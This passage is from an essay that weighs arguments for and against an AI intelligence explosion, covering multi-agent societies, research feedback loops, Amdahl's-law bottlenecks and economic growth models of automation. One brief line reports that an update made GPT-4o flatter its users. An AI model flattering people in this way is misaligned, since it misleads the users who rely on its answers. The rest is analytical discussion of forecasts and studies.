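- Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not need to understand what the whole system did for the economy.

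Language models continue the series, since developers train them on what people have written to one another. Evans and colleagues expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. In some groups, one person would direct many agents, and in others, one agent would serve many people. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results, and the copies could do the same. Intelligence would grow "like a city, not a single meta-mind". Developers would therefore have to put as much effort into the rules and institutions for agents as into the agents themselves.

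Evans and colleagues think an intelligence explosion has already begun. They reject only the idea that it takes the form of a single mind.

The history is a reasonable argument that organisation matters, but it doesn't show that individual ability matters less. Human ancestors' brains grew a great deal over the same period, and chimpanzees would not develop bureaucracies even if they had access to written records. Each new social unit needed members capable of taking part in it. Better AI models and better organisation may well depend on each other in the same way.

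### Debates inside one model

Evans and colleagues also rely on an experiment by Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), a team that included Evans and Agüera y Arcas. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, investigates why reasoning models do better than ordinary ones. They compared DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion, each with an ordinary model of the same family and size.

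The team collected the models' written reasoning on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. They then used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to identify four kinds of conversational behaviour in that reasoning: asking and answering questions, shifting to another perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. A human rater checked Gemini's judgements and largely agreed with them.

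Reasoning models tend to write more, so the team adjusted for length. R1 was still 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to shift perspective. For QwQ, the differences were 46 and 38 points. Ordinary models rarely did any of this, whether they had 8 billion parameters or 671 billion, so size alone had not produced these behaviors.

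But a model might pick up a conversational style in training without benefiting from it. To test for cause and effect, Kim and colleagues intervened in a much smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter descendant of R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, and chose one that activates on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" They amplified this feature while the model played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. On 1,024 problems, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they suppressed the feature, it fell to 23.8%.

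Doubling the accuracy is a large effect, but it is not clear that debate caused it. Amplifying the feature also made the model check its work much more often. Suppressing the feature reduced perspective shifts and conflicts about as much as amplifying it had increased them, yet lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. The team had also picked this feature deliberately, and a conversational feature chosen at random helped by only about 4 points more than a random feature of another kind. In the team's own statistical analysis, checking and similar strategies account for only about a fifth of the effect. The rest is unexplained, and the analysis does not trace it to a debate between perspectives. A simpler explanation, that "Oh!" gets the model to stop and reconsider, is still possible.

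The team also trained two models of about 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. The base model still began to question itself and change perspective. Models first trained on dialogues improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early on. This is better evidence that conversation is a useful way to reason, at least for small models and the few tasks the team tried.

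Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of leading reasoning models on hard problems. That claim goes further than their experiment, in which they intervened on a small model playing an arithmetic game. Even if they are right, all of the debating took place inside one model, which had learned to do it through ordinary training. The experiment may show that good reasoning takes the form of a conversation among several participants, but if so, a single model can supply all of them.

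### What the "self" would be

The AI researcher François Chollet made a related argument in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always specialised for some environment, that a brain achieves little without the culture around it, and that civilisation as a whole, rather than any individual, designs better machines. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries give scientists better tools, but argued that its progress has been roughly linear despite an enormous increase in effort.

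This is a good argument against a lone machine that starts from nothing, but today's models start from a large part of what civilisation has written down, and many copies can work together. The comparison with science is harder to dismiss, but it can also support the opposite conclusion. If growing effort has so far only just made up for growing difficulty, the outcome depends on how fast effort grows. With AI it could grow faster, because a company can start new copies of a model in minutes, while new scientists take decades to grow up and study.

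Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, disputes that those copies would add much. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, since agents today are usually many instances of one trained model. A loop needs fresh variety in its inputs to keep improving. Salvaggio expects that without it the agents will converge on the same tasks and ideas, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until it produces only noise.

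Suppose each copy of a model gets 30% of questions wrong, and nine copies vote on every answer. The majority is wrong only about 10% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 30% of the time if they all make the same mistakes, however many copies vote. Copies with the same parameters have learned the same things, so many of their mistakes will probably coincide. But developers can make copies behave differently by giving them different instructions, information and tools. Kim and colleagues, using another AI model to count, found as many as seven distinct perspectives in a single piece of R1's reasoning.

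Salvaggio's evidence is a study from the summer of 2026, in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design and run the experiments and interpret the results, and the human researchers graded their work. The agents coped with the engineering, but they persisted with approaches that had obviously failed and were bad at deciding what evidence would answer the question. Such poor judgement is a serious weakness in an automated researcher, but the study as Salvaggio describes it doesn't show whether a mixed group of models would have judged any better.

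### Ten thousand copies

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that the effort took 10,000 agents 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work for a single agent. According to ClawBeat's *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem* (2026), the agents ran on an unreleased model and used millions of dollars' worth of computing power. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that their earlier research, which they had entered into OpenAI's Codex model, may have influenced the result.

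The agents were copies of one model, but Evans and colleagues could equally see them as an early example of a society whose members divided up a problem too big for any one of them. If the mathematicians are right, people also belonged to that society, whether or not they meant to.

The success also does not show that organisation made the difference. Suppose a single agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the proof. Ten thousand agents working separately would almost certainly find it at least once, and a computer could check which attempts were correct. To measure what cooperation adds, researchers would have to give the same computing power to each of three setups: one agent working for a very long time, many agents that cannot communicate, and many that can. Kim and colleagues' adjustment for length is a small step towards this comparison, but it covers only one model's working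 at a time.

In the simple model of the research loop, the exponent λ measures how much extra researchers add once some of them duplicate each other's work. If copies of a model all have the same ideas, λ is low and the loop is more likely to fade, as Salvaggio expects. If good organisation lets them divide the work and correct each other, λ is higher and a runaway is more likely. Evans and colleagues direct their argument against the traditional singularity, but if they are right about agents, it would strengthen the case for a runaway.

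Genewein and colleagues treat all of this as compatible. They define superintelligence by comparison with large organisations of people, and either a group of agents or a single system could meet that standard. The four routes to superintelligence, from scaling to recursive improvement, can proceed at the same time, and progress on one helps the others. By their conservative estimate, the cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. A run that costs millions of dollars today would then cost a few dollars. The chips and efficiency gains that make larger models possible would also make very large societies of agents cheap to run.

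"No single scaled model will get there" is therefore true if it means that a company cannot reach self-sustaining acceleration just by enlarging a model with fixed methods. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because Good's argument is about a series of machines and never required one model to do everything. If the claim means that only a society of different minds could get there, the evidence so far doesn't establish that, and thousands of copies of one model might be enough of a society. The objection would be much stronger if the society had to include people, or if the agents could learn what they needed only by trying things out in the world, because extra copies would then spend much of their time waiting for people or for results.

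## The case that feedback from the world is slow

Suppose a research project takes ten months. The researchers spend three of them thinking, programming and analysing results, and the other seven waiting for experiments to finish. If an AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take seven months, so it would be only about 1.4 times faster. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes

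$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

times faster. Here $p$ is 0.3. Thinking twice as fast makes the project 1.18 times faster, thinking ten times as fast makes it 1.37 times faster, and thinking a million times as fast makes it 1.43 times faster. Better AI helps at first and then hardly at all.

Many people who doubt a runaway think most improvement depends on testing ideas in the world, which takes time. An AI can produce ideas at any speed, but to find out which ones are right, somebody has to run an experiment, treat a patient or sell a product, and then wait for the results. If every round of improvement includes seven months of waiting, no round can take less than seven months, however capable the AI becomes.

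But the waiting can shrink too. If the AI chose its experiments well enough to need only half as many, the project would take three and a half months. If simulations replaced nine tenths of the experiments, it would take three weeks, which is 14 times faster than before. A loop could accelerate even if its rounds stayed the same length, provided each round achieved more than the last. Newman (2023), in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, doubts that there will be a runaway but grants that AI well above human level would presumably get more out of each experiment. The possible speedup therefore depends a good deal on how much of the waiting is avoidable, which varies enormously between fields.

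### Proofs, cars and laboratories

The game-playing program AlphaZero took a few hours to become better at chess than any human, by playing against itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers used a similar loop. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. The process took more than two decades. A driving mistake, unlike a lost chess game, can kill someone, so developers could not make each round of driving much bigger than the one before.

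Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits wherever AI needs knowledge that nobody has yet. Researchers have to try a drug or an economic policy on people to learn whether it works, and societies probably won't let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly. Organisations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so an AI would have to learn it on the job in each industry, and perhaps separately in each company.

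Simulation is the obvious way to avoid waiting for feedback from the world, but it works best when people already know the rules, as they do in chess. One of the essay's examples is a tool from the company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. That was an excellent clue in old records, but it wasn't yet available on the ward when the tool was supposed to warn the doctor. The case shows how use can expose an error that testing missed. It also suggests that some errors can be found without waiting for use to expose them, because a sufficiently careful AI might have spotted this one by reading the list of inputs.

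Mathematics has far quicker feedback. An AI can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and quickly find out whether the proof holds without running an experiment. This probably helps explain how OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. No such check exists for a new drug, which has to go through trials however quickly it was designed.

In experimental fields, faster thinking may only lengthen the backlog of untested hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory produces ten hypotheses a month, which is as many as it can test, and one in ten is true. If AI doubles the supply of hypotheses without improving them, the laboratory still makes one discovery a month and the backlog grows by ten. But if AI also picks out the ten most promising, and three of those are true, the laboratory makes three times as many discoveries with the same equipment. The backlog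 grows in both cases, so a growing backlog would not by itself show that AI had failed to speed up discovery.

Automated laboratories could reduce the waiting more directly. Robots can work through the night, and a hundred of them can test a hundred materials in the time one takes to test one. But they cannot make cells grow faster, and adding robots doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Even work that should divide up easily can be hard to spread across robots. Import AI (2026) describes ENPIRE, an NVIDIA project in which AI agents improve the behaviour of real robots. Adding robots created infrastructure problems, and the work did not naturally run in parallel. This was one project, and engineers may well solve its problems, but running a second copy of a proof checker doesn't raise similar ones.

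### From invention to use

Even when an AI company gets its answers quickly, other people still have to put the result to use. Narayanan and Kapoor separate three steps that happen at different speeds. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation, as they use the word, turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product, and it may first require new working habits, a different kind of organisation or a change in the law.

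They give several pieces of evidence that the last two steps are slow. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electricity hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign whole factories around production lines before they gained much from it.

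Quick adoption does not guarantee large gains either. Software companies, which adopted AI faster than almost anyone, are the test case in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026). The paper describes a software project as a sandwich: people decide what to make, somebody writes the code, and people deliver the result to those who need it. AI has shortened the coding. In September, Narayanan added that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but that they release software only moderately faster and it is unclear whether users are better off. As in the ten-month project, waiting limits the gain, but here the wait is for people's decisions.

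All this is good evidence against sudden economic change, but much weaker evidence against a runaway in AI research, because slow adoption need not slow the laboratories. A research loop needs only one adopter, an AI company that wants the new model as soon as it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", since they are mainly concerned with AI's effects on society. In the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called their framework correct and useful unless and until there is a discontinuity. A runaway would be a discontinuity, so the framework alone cannot rule it out.

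Slow adoption could still limit how much AI companies spend on chips, which they pay for partly with money from customers. If customers are slow to find uses for AI, investors may also lose patience. Computing power would then grow more slowly, but this would not stop a loop that could run on the chips a company already had.

Narayanan and Kapoor make one claim about the loop itself in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence because an AI cannot remove the external bottlenecks to "building and deploying" powerful AI by improving its own design. The bottlenecks to deploying AI are fairly clear from their essay, but whether anything outside the laboratory also slows the building of AI is less clear.

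### What AI research has to wait for

Most AI research happens on computers. A researcher can change a training program, run it and read the score without waiting for patients or regulators. The time and chips needed for each run still limit the research, but results come far sooner than in a drug trial.

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, thinks this picture leaves out most of the work. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), he points out that the programs furthest above human ability, such as the Go player AlphaGo, trained in closed domains, where nothing outside the domain affected the task. AI research is not closed in this way. Some parts of it have a simple measure of success, such as how well a model predicts text or how fully a program uses its chips, but he does not think those parts limit progress.

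The harder parts involve judgement about data, and Lambert quotes a saying that machine learning has no new ideas, only new datasets. While training a model called Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial examples about following instructions also improved the model's mathematics. He calls this a lucky find, and an optimiser guided by scores would not have found it. A change can also damage something developers were not measuring well, as when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. Lambert doubts that an AI supervisor could watch for such problems.

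If he is right, AI progress depends on data gathered from use. Developers release a model, find out where it fails and collect examples to correct it, much as the makers of self-driving cars did. An AI trying to improve its successor would have to wait for people to use the current model.

Some of this feedback is quick. ChatGPT reportedly had about 100 million users when Newman wrote in 2023, and a company with that many users can learn within hours which of two answers people prefer. It takes far longer to learn whether a year of using the model has made accountants better at their jobs. In programming and mathematics, developers can generate problems and check the answers without users. A loop limited to such narrow capabilities might therefore run with little outside feedback, while broad capabilities improved more slowly.

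Lambert returned to the subject in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026). He accepts that AI now helps to improve AI but argues that friction uses up much of the gain. He expects this friction to come from the narrow range of research that AI can automate, office politics over who gets computing power, and the difficulty of managing many agents. One researcher can find work for three or four agents, and some can for 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He argues that AI managers would soon have the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

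Lambert thought it would be "nearly impossible" to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem. Six months later, OpenAI put 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem and solved it. This is evidence against his general claim. It is weaker evidence against his view of AI research, because the agents were working on mathematics, where a computer could reject their mistakes. His examples from Tülu 3 and GPT-4o concern qualities that a computer can't check in this way.

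### Thorstad's five reasons

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general argument, in which slow feedback is one of several obstacles. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) describes the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above that of people. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI could approach human intelligence, and directs all five of his objections at the growth that is supposed to follow.

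Thorstad first argues that long periods of accelerating growth are rare, so anyone who predicts one needs strong evidence that it will happen, not just that it is possible. The rarer such growth is, the stronger the evidence must be. In the discussion below Harris (2024), *Summary*, Thorstad maintained that economies had moved from slower to faster kinds of growth, but that none of these was itself accelerating growth. Ryan Greenblatt, a critic, replied that moving from slower to faster growth sounded very much like acceleration.

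Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. An AI doing research would face the same problem. The problem is real, but the standard model of the research loop already includes it and still allows a runaway if returns are high enough. When the researcher Jaime Sevilla raised a similar objection, Thorstad agreed that diminishing returns are not decisive.

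The third reason is bottlenecks, another case of Amdahl's law. If nine tenths of a process becomes instant and the rest does not change, the process is only ten times faster. Thorstad expects some steps to be hard to speed up, particularly in hardware, where companies have to mine materials and build factories. One commenter on Harris's summary answered that the inputs to AI can partly replace each other. If data runs short, for example, developers can look for methods that need less of it, or use computing power to make more. This is a fair reply when a substitute exists, but clinical trials don't have one, at least for now.

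The fourth reason is physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them into the same space makes the circuit overheat. These limits matter most for the production loop. A research loop that improved software on existing chips would not run into them directly, though software can only get so much out of a chip.

Last, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But the result depends on the scale used to measure performance.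 As Ord's chess example showed, steady gains in Elo rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Thorstad replies that believers should propose a better measure of intelligence and show that intelligence grows exponentially by that measure. This is reasonable, but his own conclusion needs a trustworthy measure just as much.

### Two arguments he rejects

Thorstad then applies these reasons to two well-known defences of the singularity. Chalmers had supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a fairly small difference in design ability meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent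 than Turing but did not design computers.

Thorstad's other target is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which divides the effort that goes into improving AI, $O$, by the effort needed for each unit of improvement, $R$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Suppose the AI does the work, so that $O$ is proportional to its intelligence $I$. If $R$ is constant, $I$ grows exponentially. If $R$ falls in proportion to $1/I$, $I$ grows at a rate proportional to $I^2$ and reaches infinity at a finite date. Bostrom justified the falling $R$ by assuming that the capacity of computer systems had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold.

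This correction is right but too small to rescue his conclusion. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If effort rose only 18-fold, the effort per additional transistor still fell steeply, and putting those numbers into Bostrom's formula gives growth proportional to about $I^{1.8}$ instead of $I^2$, which also reaches infinity. Thorstad's objection therefore relies on his claim that intelligence grows far more slowly than transistor counts. That claim depends on how intelligence is measured, which is an unsolved problem.

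His argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Chalmers and Bostrom offered few measurements, and Forethought's 2025 estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

### Loops that levelled off

Newman starts by observing that feedback loops are common but rarely run away. Teachers train other teachers, but teaching does not keep improving without limit. Engineers use computers to design better chips, which then run the design software faster, but chip design has not run away either. To explain why, Newman imagines a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets. It pays $5 million for research that makes production 3% cheaper. That saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, and the company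 cannot use the savings to fund an accelerating series of improvements.

Other loops do run fast for a while. Smartphone sales grew explosively from 2010 until about 2015, when most people who wanted a smartphone had one. The usual model for this is the S-curve:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = ky\left(1-\frac{y}{M}\right)$$

When $y$ is 1% of the limit $M$, the percentage growth rate is 99% of what it would be without a limit. At 10% of the limit it is still 90%, a slowdown that would be hard to notice in noisy data. Lambert writes that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential" (a sigmoid is an S-curve). This is also a problem for the sceptics, because early data that can't rule out a nearby limit can't show that there is one either.

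Thorstad's example is world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In a famous 1960 model, it reached infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad treats this as a modest outcome. It is modest compared with infinity, but it is also almost seven times the population of 1900. Similarly, few people would call the result modest if a loop in AI research levelled off after making AI a thousand times more efficient.

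Progress can also continue through a series of S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens. In 2023, Newman expected generative AI to level off well short of superhuman general ability until somebody found ways to add capacities such as memory. Lambert lists several waves since then: larger models, models that reason at length, and now automating much of the work of building models. He thinks the overall trend will be closer to linear than exponential because he does not expect AI to find the next wave by itself.

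Newman proposed signs that would show whether AI progress was heading for a runaway. One was AI moving from routine programming to more important work, such as designing training methods, which he considered necessary for a runaway but not sufficient. That shift has at least begun, since Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's model research under supervision. The sign he put first was how fast AI improves compared with how fast research spending grows. If progress continues only because companies keep spending exponentially more, he would count that as evidence against a runaway, since spending has to level off eventually.

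## What the automation of production has done to economic growth

People have been automating work for at least two centuries without causing runaway economic growth. One combine harvester replaced dozens of farm workers, robots took over the welding in car factories, and computers took over most arithmetic. Over the past 150 years, income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year, which doubles it every 35 years. Charles Jones, the economist whose equation for research underlies the simple model of the research loop, starts from this record in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). He thinks it quite possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects the change to be slow.

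Automation may have achieved more than the steady 2% growth implies. In a talk in May 2026, Jones suggested that inventions such as electricity and semiconductors may have kept growth from slowing down, and that AI might only be the next of them. Even computers brought just one short burst of faster productivity growth. According to Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, US productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s and has been fast only once since, when output per hour rose by about 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

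### Weak links

Jones attributes the slow response to the fact that tasks in production often can't replace one another. A phone company has to design, make, advertise and distribute its phones. If it designs them brilliantly but can't make them, it has nothing to sell. A weak link is an essential task whose slow progress limits the rest of production.

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others and the economy uses 0.5% more of it relative to them, σ is 0.5. When σ is below one, people use more of whatever gets cheaper, but not enough to offset the fall in price, so they spend a smaller share of their income on it.

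Suppose a technology makes some tasks completely free and unlimited, and that these tasks now account for a share $s$ of all spending. If nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes 1/(1−*s*), which is again Amdahl's law for a project in which a share *s* of the work becomes instant. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Making half the economy free would double output, and making 90% free would raise it tenfold.

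| Share of the economy made free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (roughly, all cognitive work) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

If σ were one or more, making even a single task free would send output to infinity. The best evidence that σ is below one comes from computers. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they had in the 1970s. But the share of US business income that goes to computers and related equipment rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom, and has since fallen to 3.0%. The share fell even as computer use spread, because computers became so cheap.

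The formula also leaves out the workers whose tasks are automated. In the most favourable case, they would all move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there. Making half the economy free would then quadruple output, instead of doubling it, when σ is one half. But retraining millions of people takes years, so the gain would arrive gradually, and the formula is more accurate for the first few years than for the long run.

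Jones adds that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the dangers. Improving the economy takes progress on nearly every link, but an attacker can hack the financial system by breaking only one.

### How much growth came from automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much automation contributed to past growth. The estimates have changed from version to version. Unless another date is given, the figures below are from version 0.4, of March 2026, which carries a warning that the numbers may change. Jones and Tonetti released a newer version in November.

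In their model, output depends on a fixed set of tasks, and either machines or people can do each one:

$$Y = Z\left(\int_0^1 Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad Y_i = \psi_{ki}K_i + \psi_{\ell i}L_i$$

Here $K_i$ and $L_i$ are the machines and people working on task $i$, $\psi_{ki}$ and $\psi_{\ell i}$ are their productivities, and $Z$ is everything else that affects productivity. Firms use machines or people for each task, whichever is cheaper. New inventions offer new ways of doing existing tasks rather than adding new tasks, as when farmers went from tilling the soil by hand to using an ox and then a tractor.

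The switch from people to machines therefore produces no growth in itself. Suppose a worker costs $100 a day, and a machine that does the same job costs $150 and gets 5% cheaper every year. After about eight years the machine costs the same as the worker, and the firm switches. It saves nothing that day, but it saves 5% in the following year and more each year after that, because the machine keeps getting cheaper and the worker would not have. So automation contributed nothing to growth if one counts only the moment of switching, but it may have contributed most of it if one includes the improvements that followed.

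Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over. It listed at least 100 tasks that each industry had needed throughout the period, then estimated how automated each task was at roughly ten-year intervals. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

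The two economists combined these estimates with official data on output, wages and investment, and assumed that machines tend to take over the tasks with the highest labour costs first. This gave them a minimum estimate of how much faster machines had improved than people. They then asked how much lower productivity growth would have been if machines had kept improving at the same pace but had taken over no more tasks after the first year. Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and machines do not explain.

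| Sector | Period | Productivity growth per year | Machines' lead over people, points per year | Growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
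| Software | 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

For private business as a whole, improvements in machines account for essentially all productivity growth. About 35% of income went to machines on average, and 35% of a 3.6-point lead is about 1.3 points a year, slightly more than total productivity growth. The loss without further automation is larger for private business than for most single industries, partly because the comparison starts in 1950, so the loss has more time to build up.

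These numbers are less certain than the table suggests. The 87% assumes a σ of 0.3. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean productivity would have fallen without automation. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, put automation's share of growth at "around half". The estimate is even more sensitive to ChatGPT's answers. If machines took over tasks at half the rate it reported, their minimum lead over people in private business would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti themselves call this step their "heroic measurement".

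### Simulated futures

The second half of the paper turns this history into a forecast. Part of the economy's output pays for research, which produces ideas. The ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks and output rises, which provides more money for research. Ideas also get harder to find as they accumulate.

If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In a faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

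In the fastest scenario, which Jones showed in May under the name "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth starts at 4.7% and reaches 13%, a rate at which the economy would double in less than six years. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about the work, dates the 13% to 2040.

The fast scenarios start in 2020 with growth already above 4%, but there is no sign yet of growth that fast. Frey reports that US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, and that a measure adjusted for how hard firms were running their workers and machines grew only 0.2% over the year. The dates in these scenarios therefore make most sense as years counted from the start of a speed-up that has not yet begun.

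Whether growth explodes depends on a measure of feedback that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. As with the returns to research, the threshold is one. Roughly,

$$\Phi \approx \frac{\hat\psi_\ell + \dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{g}$$

where $\hat\psi_\ell$ is how fast people improve at their tasks (assumed to be 0.5% a year), $x$ is the share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and $g$ is the economy's initial growth rate, about 3% including population growth. With σ at 0.3, the historical pattern gives a Φ of about 1, or 0.95 when they calculate it more carefully. The computer-industry pattern gives about 2.

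In the historical scenario, machine productivity doubles about 1.4 times whenever cumulative research doubles. By Forethought's measure of returns, that is well above the threshold for a runaway and would be enough to cause one if machines did everything. Φ is still below one because people still do tasks that account for almost two thirds of costs, and their productivity hardly improves. Weak links like these can therefore limit growth in the whole economy even when research on machines has high returns.

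The historical scenario is so close to the threshold that a small change in assumptions moves it across. In January, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 and got a Φ of 1.4, so growth eventually exploded. In March they lowered σ to 0.3, and growth no longer exploded, although it still approached 19% a year in the very long run. The forecasts for this century barely changed. Projected output in 2060 was 19% above the old trend in January and 13% above it in March.

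Jones and Tonetti also compared three assumptions about how far automation will eventually go. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth rises for a long time and then sinks towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In an intermediate case, the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. With automation at its historical pace, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. Growth could therefore speed up in the coming decades without the statistics showing whether it would end in an explosion.

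### What a singularity would do to the statistics

The theory behind these endings goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* by Aghion, Jones and Jones, which treats AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation and examines the conditions under which it could cause a singularity. They found that bottlenecks can hold growth back even when automation is far advanced, but that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

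Full automation changes so much because output would no longer depend on the number of people. Suppose machines do all the work, a fifth of output goes into making more machines, and 5% of machines wear out each year. If each dollar's worth of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, the stock of machines grows by 3% a year. If better ideas double that output to 80 cents, the stock grows by 11%, and if they double it again, by 27%. Each improvement raises the growth rate as well as the level of output.

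In such an economy, all income would go to the owners of machines and other capital. A rise in capital's share of income is therefore one possible sign of an approaching singularity. The share has been fairly stable for most of the past century because machines took over more tasks, which raised it, while the tasks they already did became cheaper, which lowered it by roughly as much.

The economist William Nordhaus turned this kind of reasoning into a set of tests in a 2015 paper, which Aghion and colleagues cite. His indicators included capital's share of income and relative prices, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Jones and Tonetti's data can be used to update the first of these. Capital's share of private business income was 35% in 1950, 33% in 1975 and 2000, and 42% in 2023. A singularity would require the share to rise, but at the pace since 2000 it would take another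 century and a half to reach 100%. The recent rise may also have other causes, such as companies with little competition charging higher prices, which Jones and Tonetti's method assumes does not happen.

However, the share of income going to computers has fallen since 2000. If the economy could easily replace other inputs with computing, that share should have risen as computer prices collapsed. These data show that no singularity was under way by the early 2020s, but they are weaker evidence about the next 20 years because most of them come from before AI could do much useful work.

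### How long the last tasks will take

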